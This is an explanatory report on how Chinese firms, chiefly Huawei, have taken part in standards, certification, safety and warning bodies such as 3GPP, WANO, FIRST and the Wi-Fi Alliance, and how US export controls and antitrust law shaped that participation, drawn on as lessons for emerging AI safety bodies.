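# Chinese companies in global industry associations: lessons from telecoms, chips, nuclear power, aviation and chemicals for AI safety bodies

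## What kinds of industry bodies do Chinese and Western firms share?

Industry bodies are organizations in which companies, most of them competitors, work together on tasks such as agreeing how a phone connects to a network or studying why a reactor at another company's plant shut down. Chinese companies have belonged to many of these bodies for decades, alongside American, European, Japanese and Korean companies. TechNode (2019) reported that the computer-security forum FIRST had Alibaba, Apple, Cisco and Google as members in 2019. Mixed membership, meaning membership of one body by companies from both China and the United States or its allies, was ordinary for a long time.

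Shared membership became a political matter in May 2019, when the US government put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on a trade blacklist. Some industry bodies suspended the company, while others kept it as a member throughout. The pressure has continued. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates the Chinese Communist Party for the US Congress, wrote to Huawei's American research company, Futurewei, about its "capture of critical standards organizations". Which bodies kept both Chinese and Western members under this pressure, and what did they give up to do so? AI developers now face a similar problem. They have begun to form AI safety bodies, through which they set safety practices or share information about the risks of advanced models. It is an open question whether these resemble the industry bodies that kept both Chinese and Western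 members or the ones that did not.

### Five kinds of work

A standards organization writes shared technical specifications. In telecoms the main one is the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), whose members write the specifications for 4G and 5G mobile networks. A certification body tests products against a specification and lets those that pass carry its mark, as the Wi-Fi Alliance does for routers and laptops. A trade association represents an industry's common interests to governments and the public. The GSMA does this for mobile operators, for instance when governments decide who may use which radio frequencies.

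Other bodies deal with safety more directly. An inspecting body sends experts into its members' operations, as the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does at power stations around the world. The industry set up WANO in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident. A warning body, such as the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), circulates news of incidents or flaws. FIRST's members tell one another about cyberattacks and about vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit.

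Many bodies do several of these things. WANO also sends its members reports on serious events, with recommendations it expects them to carry out, and its review teams later check how well they did so, according to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*. Classifying each committee or program by what it shares is therefore more useful than classifying whole organizations.

### What members hand one another

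In a standards organization, members exchange drafts meant for publication. Under 3GPP's *Working Procedures* (2025), at least four member companies must back new work. Their engineers bring proposals to technical groups, and once a group approves the finished specification, standards bodies in China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States turn it into their own standards. A company that proposes a technique reveals something about its research, but it chooses what to reveal and expects that information to become public. Certification reveals even less, because a manufacturer sends its device to a test laboratory and its rivals generally learn only that the device passed.

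Trade associations produce policy positions and statistics. The statistics are usually aggregated, meaning they are combined across companies or regions so that nobody can pick out one company's results. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers such figures unlikely to raise competition concerns when they describe the past and an independent third party collects them. Under guidelines that US agencies wrote for health-care providers and withdrew in 2023, the data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five participants, none of whom accounted for more than 25% of any figure.

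WANO's members share far more sensitive information. In a peer review, experts from other members examine one member's operations. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, said in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that a team of 15 or 20 people spends two or three weeks at a station, compares what it finds with the industry's best practice, and leaves recommendations. He did not consider this an inspection, because the team does not check whether the station obeys national regulations. The reports are usually confidential so that operators will discuss their weaknesses without publicity at home or interference from a regulator. After a review, the member's chief executive also receives a confidential numerical score, as WANO's leadership explained in the EPRI Journal (2017). More recently, WANO has begun to collect around 60 performance indicators from every reactor each quarter, according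 to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. Competing operators, whom Engkvist called "hostages of each other", accept this scrutiny because a serious accident anywhere would damage them all.

FIRST's members share technical findings that may need to be kept secret, such as a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet. The forum maintains the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, which defines four labels for how widely recipients may share a message. Red restricts a message to the individuals who received it, amber and green allow progressively wider sharing, and clear sets no limit. The labels don't technically prevent anyone from sharing a message, so the scheme works only as far as members trust one another.

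Confidential inspection reports and secret findings carry the most risk. They can describe unfixed weaknesses, so a leak would help an attacker, a rival or a hostile government. Sharing them can also create legal problems. US export rules largely exempt technical information that anyone may read, but a body may need a government license to share members-only information with certain foreign companies. The *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, give the example of joint research with a blacklisted university. The results of fundamental research fall outside the rules, but research loses that status if a participant restricts publication of its results or methods. A standards organization can avoid much of the legal problem by publishing its information. If WANO did the same, its members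 would be less candid, and if FIRST did, attackers would learn which weaknesses to target.

### How a company belongs

In the simplest arrangement, companies join directly. Nuclear operators, for example, join WANO and affiliate with one or more of its regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, according to WANO's membership page.

Companies join some other bodies through a national or regional association. 3GPP, for example, is a joint activity of seven standards bodies, including CCSA in China, ETSI in Europe and ATIS in the United States, and has no legal existence of its own. A company takes part by joining one of these partners, and its 3GPP membership ends if it resigns, ceases to exist or is expelled by that partner. A large company may hold several memberships through different partners, so if the American partner expelled it, it would keep any membership it held through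 the Chinese or European one.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that carry internet traffic, has no formal membership and is open to all, according to the online guide *Why standards exist, and who writes them*. People take part as individual experts, so there is no company membership to suspend. However, US export rules can still apply to what an engineer from a blacklisted company learns there.

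Most technical bodies try to decide by consensus. 3GPP defines this as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. If consensus fails, the chair may call a vote. A proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so opponents with 30% can block it. When only a small minority objects, the chair can instead declare a "working agreement", which lets the majority's approach go ahead unless a challenger forces a vote and the approach gets less than 71%.

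A 3GPP member that misses three ordinary face-to-face meetings of a group in a row loses its place on that group's voting list, and it typically has to attend two more before it can vote again. Companies with many subsidiaries can cast several votes, up to 16 per corporate group and eight through any one partner. These rules favor companies that send many engineers to many meetings, year after year. A company kept away for a while by sanctions or travel restrictions can lose its vote even if nobody decided to remove it.

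Suspension temporarily removes some or all of a member's rights, while expulsion ends the membership. The difference matters to a body that acts under legal pressure and hopes to reverse its decision later. When FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019, it said it regretted the step and intended to work with Huawei and the US export office on the concerns about Huawei's participation, according to Fierce Telecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*.

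### The Entity List, and why a body's legal home matters

FIRST acted because of the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of parties to whom Americans and others may not send certain goods, software and technical information without a license. The license requirement applies to items covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on transfers abroad or to foreign parties. BIS first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons programs. It later expanded the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. According to a notice from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, BIS added Huawei and its non-US affiliates on those grounds, effective May 16, 2019.

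BIS says American companies may still deal with a listed firm, including buying from it, though it advises caution in every case. They need a license to send the firm items covered by the EAR, and applications usually face a presumption of denial. This is awkward for industry bodies because those items can include knowledge. Showing controlled technology to a listed company's employee, which lawyers call a deemed export, may require a license even if the employee and the American engineer sharing it are both in California.

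None of this forbids a listed company to belong to an association, but the difficulty is what other members share with it. US officials treated different kinds of exchange separately from the beginning. The temporary license they issued for Huawei in May 2019 had one provision for work on 5G standards and another for reports of security vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019).

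An industry body's country of incorporation determines which government can most easily punish it, so the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply most directly to bodies incorporated in the United States. Violations can bring criminal as well as civil penalties. Documents these bodies keep on American servers are also under US jurisdiction from the start, unless an exclusion applies, such as the one for published information. A body registered elsewhere has more freedom, but US-origin technology remains subject to the rules even when it moves between foreign countries. Within two weeks of Huawei's listing, the IETF's administrative company told participants in *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) that it was based in the United States and had to comply with US law. FIRST did not suspend Huawei until September, acting on legal advice it received after the export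 rules changed again in August, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*.

Legal advice of that kind can go out of date quickly. At present, a firm's listing does not automatically cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries. In 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend the restrictions to affiliates, then suspended it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. China's commerce ministry has its own "unreliable entity list", to which it added 11 American entities in April 2025, barring them from trade with China and from new investment there. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports another two-month pause in those measures for some American firms from November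 10, 2026. Both pauses end at about the same time, and an industry body with members in both countries has no say in what happens then.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law limits what companies can share through an industry body, even one with no Chinese members. This law, which most other countries call competition law, forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or otherwise agree not to compete. The FTC regards most of what trade associations do as harmless or good for competition, but membership gives companies no immunity from antitrust law. Sharing current prices or figures that identify individual companies is risky. The agency also warns against using information-sharing programs or safety codes to disguise price fixing. 3GPP's chairs open each meeting with a reminder to obey antitrust law, and candidates for chair must take training in it.

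American companies have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors than they used to. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

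Publication is no defense against an antitrust claim, though it does much to settle the export problem. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the consumers built their complaint from the companies' own public statements.

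## How did Huawei become a leader in 5G standards, and how did Western governments respond?

Huawei became a leader in 5G standards mainly by doing more of the work than its rivals. It sent more engineers to meetings, submitted more proposals and hired more people who already knew how the meetings ran. The Chinese government encouraged this, and some American officials and analysts suspect that the government also tells Chinese companies how to vote. Western governments restricted purchases of Huawei's equipment and urged their own companies to do more standards work, but they did not try to remove Huawei from 3GPP.

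### From a proposal to a specification

3GPP has three main technical groups, which cover the radio network, the overall system and its services, and the core network and phones. Each has working groups for narrower subjects. RAN1, for example, decides how a phone and a mast turn data into radio signals. A coordination group made up of the regional partners oversees these groups, adopts new projects and confirms the chairs of the three main groups. Each partner has one vote, so China's CCSA has as much voting power as Europe's ETSI. Japan has two partner bodies and therefore two votes.

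Companies do most of the work through numbered documents called contributions, which they submit before and during a meeting. A contribution may report a simulation, propose a change to a draft or set out a "way forward", a short statement that several companies sign to show they agree. 3GPP's document list for one RAN1 meeting, in Lisbon in October 2016, includes hundreds of contributions. On contested subjects, a moderator who also works for one of the companies summarizes the positions and drafts compromises. Formal votes on technical questions are rare, according to *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021), a study by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

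Because votes are rare, the chairs have considerable power. A chair judges whether the group has reached consensus and, if there is a vote, words the question. Under the rules that 3GPP (2026) put into effect in January 2026, members elect chairs by secret ballot for two-year terms, normally no more than two in a row. A candidate needs 71% to win on the first ballot, but in a final round between two people, the one with more votes wins. Candidates also need a letter of support from the company they represent, although they must act impartially once elected. If 30% of a group's members request it, the group votes on whether to dismiss the chair, which also requires 71%.

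Other rules limit how many leadership posts one region can hold. A working group has a chair and up to two vice-chairs, and no more than two of the three may come from companies from the same region. After four years with two leaders from one region, the group must go four years with no more than one from that region. 3GPP waives both limits if nobody else stands. It assigns a company to a region by its headquarters, so a Huawei subsidiary that joined through ETSI or the American partner, ATIS, still counts as Chinese.

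### Huawei's record in numbers

Cablefax's *Huawei Leads in LTE Standards Contributions* reports that Huawei, by its own count, had already submitted more than 7,900 contributions on 4G by October 2011. For 5G, Huawei ranked first in 2019 with 19,473 contributions, ahead of Ericsson with 15,072, according to figures from the data company IPlytics cited by ITIF. A later count by the research firm ABI, in IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023), put Huawei's contributions at 43,753, of which 3GPP had approved 15,266.

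Just 13 of 3GPP's more than 600 members had written over 78% of the papers in its 5G work when the research firm Strategy Analytics studied it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Strategy Analytics* (2020).

Chinese companies gained leadership posts slowly at first and then quickly. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, puts China's share of chairs and vice-chairs in 3GPP's technical groups at 17% in 2012, 19% in 2017 and 36% in 2021. In October 2021 Samsung held seven of these posts, Huawei six, and China Mobile, Ericsson and Qualcomm four each. Huawei's posts included the chair of the main group for system and services. Members elected Huawei's Georg Mayer to that post in a contested election in March 2019 (3GPP, 2019), two months before the US government put Huawei on the Entity List. He had already chaired the core network group for four years.

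Huawei also led in attendance. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), an academic study of four standards bodies, found that in the most recent years Huawei had more attendees than any other organization at 3GPP, at the IETF and in the group that writes the Wi-Fi specifications. It was the first company to lead in all three.

Standard-essential patents are the hardest evidence to interpret. A patent is essential if every product that follows the standard must use the patented invention, so its owner can charge every manufacturer. Companies declare which of their own patents they consider essential, and analysts disagree about how to check and count them. ITIF found that the leader in 5G could be Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm, Ericsson or Nokia, depending on the data.

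### Why the counts mislead

A contribution can be a new way of encoding a signal or a correction to one sentence. Some analysts count both, so totals vary widely with the method. SESEC credits Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm together with somewhat more than 10,000 contributions to 5G, about half the number IPlytics had counted for Huawei alone.

Counting only approved contributions corrects for some of the padding. In the 2019 figures, 3GPP had approved 30% of Huawei's contributions, 34% of Ericsson's, and 33% of both Qualcomm's and Nokia's. Huawei had submitted 29% more than Ericsson, but those rates imply that it had only about 14% more approved. ITIF also found that Huawei's share of approved 5G contributions, 22.9%, was below its 31% share of the equipment market. By that measure Huawei had less weight in 3GPP than its size would suggest, though market share is a rough yardstick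 because a company's sales don't always reflect how inventive it is.

Counting patents has a similar problem. Some analysts told ITIF's researchers, or wrote in work they cite, that Chinese companies file as many patents as possible to build a reputation. Royalties may be a better measure of the patents' value. Reports from 2017 suggested that Qualcomm could collect as much as $16.25 per phone and Ericsson $5, while Huawei said in 2021 that it expected to charge $2.50. ITIF warns that these figures come from different years and cover only phones, so they don't show conclusively which company leads either.

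Counts of leadership posts by region can understate the Chinese share, because companies also join through foreign subsidiaries. Huawei's subsidiary Futurewei, for example, belongs to ATIS, a North American standards body. When ITIF assigned each post to the parent company's home region, it found that Chinese companies had held 11 chairs, the most important posts, and 26 vice-chairs in the system and services groups since 2011. North American companies had held five chairs and 50 vice-chairs. ITIF still saw no outsized Chinese influence, partly because it treated American and European companies as having similar aims. They may have similar aims on general policy, but Ericsson and Qualcomm compete and often want different specifications.

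The study of four standards bodies compared the share of Chinese people among working-group chairs with their share among attendees. At 3GPP, the IETF and the Wi-Fi group, the share of chairs was well below the share of attendees. Huawei had more chairs than its attendance would predict, but so did other large companies. The strongest predictor of becoming a chair was previous experience in standards work. Huawei had recruited far more people with that experience than any other company, so the researchers expected it to gain more posts. Such hiring is fairly ordinary corporate behavior, and it explains much of Huawei's rise without assuming that Chinese participants voted as a bloc.

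### The 2016 decision on channel coding

The best-known test of how Chinese companies behave in 3GPP is a dispute over error correction. Noise corrupts every radio signal, so the transmitter adds extra bits calculated from the message, and the receiver uses them to find and fix errors. The method for calculating these bits is called a channel code. 3G and 4G relied heavily on turbo codes, and in 2016 RAN1 had to choose a code for 5G.

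Qualcomm led the support for low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which each check covers only a few of the transmitted bits. The receiver can run many checks at once and repeats them until the errors are gone, which makes LDPC codes fast on large blocks of data. Manufacturers also already had years of experience with them.

Huawei favored polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan had introduced only in 2009 and which no company had yet used in a commercial product. A polar code mathematically combines many uses of one noisy channel so that some of the resulting channels are almost free of noise and the others are almost useless. The transmitter sends the message on the good channels and fixed values, which the receiver already knows, on the bad ones. Austin explains in *Transmitting Data with Polar Codes* that, for an important class of channels, this can come arbitrarily close to the highest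 rate theoretically possible. Polar codes work well for short messages, but the basic decoder works out the bits one at a time, which is slow for long blocks.

When the companies took their first positions in Gothenburg in August 2016, they did not split neatly by nationality. Samsung, Nokia and Intel supported Qualcomm's paper in favor of LDPC codes, but so did the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom supported Huawei's paper in favor of polar codes, as did Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia. Ericsson, LG and CATT, a state-owned Chinese research group, wanted to keep turbo codes for at least part of the traffic.

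By the Lisbon meeting in October, most of the Chinese companies had moved toward Huawei's position. ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo now supported LDPC for large blocks and polar codes for small ones. Lenovo instead signed a Samsung paper proposing LDPC alone. Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC and Sony were among the signatories of 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), which warned of "significant risk" in implementing polar codes. The group chose LDPC for large blocks of data and postponed the decision on small ones.

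3GPP finished choosing the codes in Reno, Nevada, in November. It chose LDPC codes for the data channels, which carry things like video and web pages, and polar codes for the control channels, which carry short instructions about when and how a phone should transmit. *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by Signals Research Group analysts who attended, called the result "an agreement of sorts". According to ABI Research (2022), 3GPP kept that division in the finished 5G standard, except that some control information sent by the phone uses a simpler block code.

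The Chinese companies did not vote as a bloc in August, when even state-owned organizations disagreed. Their positions converged between August and October, as one would expect if somebody had asked them to support Huawei. But MediaTek of Taiwan and InterDigital of the United States also switched from LDPC alone to LDPC with polar codes at the same time. The combined proposal was an obvious compromise, and a company could support it simply to end the dispute. The positions are consistent with pressure on Chinese companies, but they would look much the same without it.

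### Does Beijing direct its companies' votes?

Lenovo's part in the dispute has become the standard evidence that it does. Defense One (2021) reported that a speaker at one of its events said Lenovo voted for Qualcomm's proposal, then switched its vote to Huawei's after a furious reaction at home. The dates contradict this account. Lenovo supported polar codes for the control channel in November 2016, but the furor began on May 9, 2018, when a post about the earlier vote spread on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, according to TechNode (2018). Lenovo also didn't reverse its position on a single question, since it supported LDPC for data and polar codes for control.

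Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, defended the company's votes in a public letter. He wrote that in the final round Lenovo had considered "the country's overall industrial cooperation, innovation, and development". It had chosen polar codes although it had done little technical work on them. He added that he and Huawei's founder agreed Chinese companies should be united. ITIF reads this as an admission that Lenovo put China's interests above its own. That may be right, but Liu was writing 18 months after the vote, when the public was accusing Lenovo of disloyalty, so he had good reason to make the choice sound patriotic. China Policy's *global 5G standards* summarizes a different account from a Lenovo vice-president, Huang Ying, who said that many other Chinese companies had also supported LDPC and that such debates are mainly about technology and company interests.

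There is better evidence that the Chinese government pays for standards work and tries to steer it. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, describes a coordinated national strategy in which the state subsidizes standards bodies and rewards companies for working on patents and standards. It adds that experts from private companies reportedly do much of the work inside China's technical committees, while state institutions keep formal control. According to ITIF, the concerns listed in 2020 by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, included coordinated voting, cash awards for contributions, and the splitting of contributions to raise their number. Cash awards would explain a large number of weak proposals better than they would explain coordinated voting.

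Congress ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to study Chinese influence. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2021) reviewed what American businesses had told the agency and wrote that the extent of manipulative Chinese behavior in standards bodies was "largely unknown". In a later article, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) accepted that the Chinese government has a record of trying to manipulate international organizations, but questioned the common claim that China is taking over standards bodies.

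A Chinese bloc would also have trouble winning votes. ITIF counted 710 members of 3GPP, of which 128 belonged through CCSA and another ten were Chinese companies that belonged through ETSI. Together that is about 19%, too small a share to block a proposal, let alone pass one. The share could be higher in a particular working group, depending on who attends regularly. But registering more subsidiaries no longer helps much, because 3GPP caps the votes of each corporate group. Its coordination group introduced the caps in 2023, and its voting software has applied them since February 2024, according to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*.

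This evidence doesn't establish either that Beijing dictates votes in 3GPP or that Chinese companies choose freely. A Chinese company that remembers what happened to Lenovo may hesitate to oppose Huawei even without instructions from an official. The pressure is probably greatest on subjects the Chinese public or government has noticed, and most working group decisions are too obscure to attract that attention.

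### Internet standards and the New IP proposal

Votes matter even less at the IETF. People participate as individuals, mostly by email, and the IETF expects them to argue from technical merit rather than for their employers. The chair of a working group decides when it has reached "rough consensus", without a formal vote, so a company can't win an argument by registering more subsidiaries. A committee drawn at random from volunteers selects the IETF's area directors, who appoint these chairs. A company can still gain influence by paying many good engineers to participate, as Cisco did for years and Huawei has done more recently. People from Huawei or associated companies were among the nominees for chair of the whole IETF in 2021.

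The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), by contrast, is a United Nations agency whose full members are governments, although companies can join its technical sectors. In 2019 Huawei, with support from Chinese operators and the Chinese government, presented the ITU with a plan for a redesigned internet protocol called New IP. Huawei argued that today's protocol would not meet the needs of future uses such as holographic calls and remote surgery, which require data to arrive within a guaranteed time.

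The New IP proposals would have created a new set of protocols that did not work with the existing internet, according to Oxford Information Labs, a British research company. They would also have moved work on the internet's basic protocol from the IETF, a body of engineers, to the ITU, a body of governments. Opponents feared that this would make state control of the network easier. Engineers at the IETF answered that they could extend the existing protocols to meet the needs Huawei described. The ITU never adopted New IP, though related ideas came back under other names.

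Choosing the ITU made practical sense because some governments in Africa and Asia adopt its standards as policy, so a success there can open markets. *Global Rivalry* says that newcomers to standards work, particularly Chinese companies, prefer the agency. Western companies had put most of their effort into bodies such as 3GPP and the IETF, which left room for others at the ITU. The same study warns that if the Western-led bodies seem closed to Asian companies, those companies will have more reason to take their work elsewhere.

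### How Western governments responded

Politicians often confuse the question of whether to buy Huawei's equipment with the question of whether Huawei may help write the specifications that every supplier follows. Governments that bar the equipment from national networks are worried about spying, sabotage or dependence on a Chinese supplier. Barring it does not remove the company's ideas, because a network built entirely by Ericsson or Nokia still uses polar codes on its control channels.

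In remarks that IEEE ComSoc reported in 2020, Mike Rogers, a former congressman who had co-written an early US report on Huawei, said Britain's decision to allow Huawei into parts of its network showed that America had failed to explain what "Chinese dominance of 5G means". Britain reversed that decision the same year and told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Neither decision affected Huawei's membership of 3GPP. In 2021 Sihan Bo Chen, who ran the GSMA's work in Greater China, told the *South China Morning Post* that 3GPP had not excluded any Chinese company so far.

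US export rules affected standards work for a time. Some American-based bodies suspended Huawei in 2019, and for a short period that year 3GPP's chairs opened meetings with a statement about complying with the rules. The US government later made it easier for American companies to work on standards alongside Huawei, because the restrictions risked keeping those companies away too.

After that, American policy concentrated on getting more Americans to take part in standards work. The Biden administration's national standards strategy of May 2023 covered critical and emerging technologies, including communications networks and AI. It promised more research funding, more training in standards work and closer cooperation with allies, while leaving companies to lead the work. ITIF had recommended a similar approach in 2021, including a tax credit for companies' spending on standards. It had also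 warned against having the government coordinate American companies' positions, because this could encourage unfair tactics and split global standards. This objection has some force, since the US accuses China of organizing its companies' votes in the same way.

The European Union instead changed the voting rules for some of its standards. The European Commission asks three bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write standards that support EU law. ETSI had let companies, including non-European ones, vote directly on these standards. Since July 2023, only delegates of national standards bodies from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area can take the main decisions on these requests, from accepting them to adopting the finished standard. Companies can still propose text and join the discussion. The rule restricts American companies as much as Chinese ones, and it doesn't cover ordinary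 work in 3GPP, where a member that joined through ETSI keeps its vote.

Some American politicians want to go further. In its 2025 letter to Futurewei, the House committee charged that Huawei had captured standards organizations. By then, six years of export controls had left the company's 3GPP work largely intact.

### 6G work so far

Chinese and Western companies are working together on 3GPP's technical studies for 6G, which began in 2025. In the working-group elections that August, one core network group chose a chair from Ericsson and a vice-chair from China Telecom, according to TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze*. The United States and nine allied countries had endorsed common principles for 6G in February 2024. The principles called for trusted technology and secure supply chains, but also for global standards that industry develops openly.

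American and Chinese companies are working on channel coding again, this time for 6G and with much less conflict. Apple moderated the discussion of control channels in Bengaluru in August 2025, according to 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025) ("AI" here stands for "agenda item"). ZTE moderated the coding discussion in Gothenburg in February 2026. The study starts from the compromise reached in Reno, using both LDPC and polar codes, and considers extensions to them, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026).

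## Which technical bodies suspended Huawei in 2019, and how did it return?

While 3GPP kept Huawei, several other technical bodies restricted the company or dropped its name from their member lists in May 2019, including the Wi-Fi Alliance, the SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, and the Bluetooth SIG, which manages the short-range wireless standard used in headphones and keyboards. Huawei suspended its own membership of JEDEC, which writes standards for memory chips and other microelectronics. All four bodies listed Huawei again by about May 30, although the US government still had it blacklisted. Most likely, their lawyers decided Huawei could remain a member if nobody gave it unpublished American technology.

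### Two weeks in May

The US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on May 16 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). The next day Huawei told JEDEC that it would "voluntarily suspend its membership" until the US government removed the restrictions, a JEDEC spokesperson told Nikkei (iPhone in Canada, *Wi-Fi Alliance, SD Association Limit Huawei's Access to Future Standards*). Huawei evidently meant to return, although TechNode (2019) called the move a withdrawal. A week later, JEDEC's website still listed Huawei's representative as a director.

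News of the other restrictions came out around May 24. The Wi-Fi Alliance said it had "temporarily restricted" Huawei's participation in activities covered by the US order, without revoking its membership. Android Authority's *HUAWEI pushed out of Wi-Fi Alliance* (2019) printed the full statement, although the article's headline contradicted it.

Accounts of the SD Association differ more. It took Huawei's name off its member list and said it was complying with Commerce Department orders. TechNode reported this as an expulsion. On May 29 the association denied suspending Huawei but admitted limiting its power, according to *Memory Card Industry Group Denies Suspending Huawei's Membership* (Hou and Li, 2019). It also said that it had temporarily "modified" Huawei's status and that the name was missing because of "a technical issue". Engadget then retracted its claims that Huawei had lost its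 membership and could not use SD branding on future devices, in *Huawei's SD Association status was temporarily 'modified'* (2019). The association attributed the change in status to the US order, though a website fault might explain the missing name.

There is less evidence about the Bluetooth SIG. SlashGear's *The WiFi, Bluetooth And SD Alliances Just Let Huawei Back In* and CGTN's *Huawei reinstated membership by industry associations of SD cards, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi* both reported that the group had dropped Huawei and then restored it, but neither quoted the group explaining why. SlashGear also incorrectly wrote that the Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association had not commented.

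By May 29 Huawei was back on the membership lists of the Wi-Fi Alliance, the SD Association and JEDEC. Cheng and Ma (2019), in *Global standard setting bodies repose faith in Huawei*, found it on all three lists the next day, as well as that of the group that promotes USB. They wrote that Huawei had "remained" a member, which plays down the interruption. They also reported that PCI-SIG, which specifies how components connect inside a computer, had suspended Huawei and told PCI-SIG staff to exclude it from emails and activities.

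Some bodies took no position at first. Lynn Barra of INCITS, an American group that writes computing standards, told members by email that its lawyers were still studying the listing. Some committees were due to meet the following week, possibly before the lawyers finished, so she left each company to decide whether to attend.

### What Huawei lost and what it kept

Huawei mainly lost a say in future standards. JEDEC, for example, recruits members by pointing out that they see proposals before publication. A company without that access learns about a new type of memory later than its rivals and cannot argue for changes to the draft.

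It is less clear whether Huawei lost certification. The Next Web expected that Huawei's new devices could still use Wi-Fi but that the Wi-Fi Alliance would not certify them. The alliance's statement did not mention certification. That month, the Boston law firm Gesmer Updegrove advised membership bodies that they could go on certifying Huawei's products, provided they did not hand over unpublished information, hardware or proprietary software in the process (*Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei*, 2019).

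Huawei could still build products to any published standard, and it said on May 26 that the restrictions would not affect its current products and services. It also kept more influence over Wi-Fi than the coverage suggested, because the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the New York-based professional society that writes the underlying radio specification, let it keep making proposals and voting.

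Huawei was off JEDEC's list for at most 12 days, and the other absences lasted about a week. Standards usually take years to write, so such short absences probably did Huawei little harm, unless the restrictions continued after its name reappeared.

### Why the bodies listed Huawei again so soon

Some reporters attributed Huawei's return to the temporary license that the Commerce Department had issued for certain dealings with the company. NDTV reported a suggestion that Huawei might be removed from the lists again when the license expired after 90 days. But the license took effect on May 20, according to White & Case (2019), several days before the restrictions became news. The standards work it covered was also for 5G, which does not obviously include memory cards or Bluetooth. Gesmer Updegrove thought the wording was unfortunate because it left unclear whether other standards work was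 forbidden or had never been a problem.

New legal advice is a better explanation. A person familiar with the matter told The Paper, a Chinese news site, that the suspensions were an emergency response and that the bodies would reinstate Huawei once they were sure there was no problem, according to CGTN. This comes from a single anonymous source, but it fits the advice lawyers were giving. Gesmer Updegrove told bodies that they could keep Huawei as a member and listen to its contributions, but should not show it drafts or admit it to closed discussions of American technology, even if they planned to publish the results later. A body following that advice could list Huawei as a member again at once and still withhold much of what members pay for.

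The bodies may therefore also have changed the terms of Huawei's membership. The SD Association and the Wi-Fi Alliance described a partial restriction, but neither published the terms or said when the restriction ended. Android Authority assumed that Huawei's return to the Wi-Fi Alliance's list also restored the company's early access to new technology. That is possible, but the list alone isn't enough to confirm it.

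Huawei's return did not mean that the US government had approved it. On June 6 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates US standards work, told the Commerce Department that it believed the listing did not affect open standards work, according to ANSI (2019). The department answered such questions in August, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting* (2019). Members would need a license to share unpublished American technology with Huawei in closed meetings, emails or document stores. That month the department also dropped the standards clause from the temporary license, according to *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Technology to Huawei*. The security forum FIRST suspended Huawei weeks later. The department withdrew the opinion in June 2020, when it issued a more permissive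 rule.

### IEEE's limit on peer reviewers

IEEE at first treated its standards work and its journals differently. On May 19 its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, ruled that companies on the US Entity List could attend standards meetings, submit proposals and vote. The association argued in its *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual* that anyone who pays the fee may attend and that US export rules don't cover information presented at such open meetings.

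Three days later IEEE (2019) told its volunteers that a company on the Entity List could not see other people's journal submissions until IEEE had accepted them. Manuscripts under review are unpublished, so sending one to a reviewer at Huawei might have counted as an export. Huawei staff could still review papers after acceptance, but by then IEEE had already decided to publish them.

The China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, cut ties with an IEEE division in protest (Tang, 2019, *IEEE Reverses Restrictions on Huawei Peer Review Participation*). Many IEEE members also objected. On June 2, IEEE's president announced that it had lifted the restriction after asking the US government how far the rules applied (Moura, 2019, *A message from the IEEE President*).

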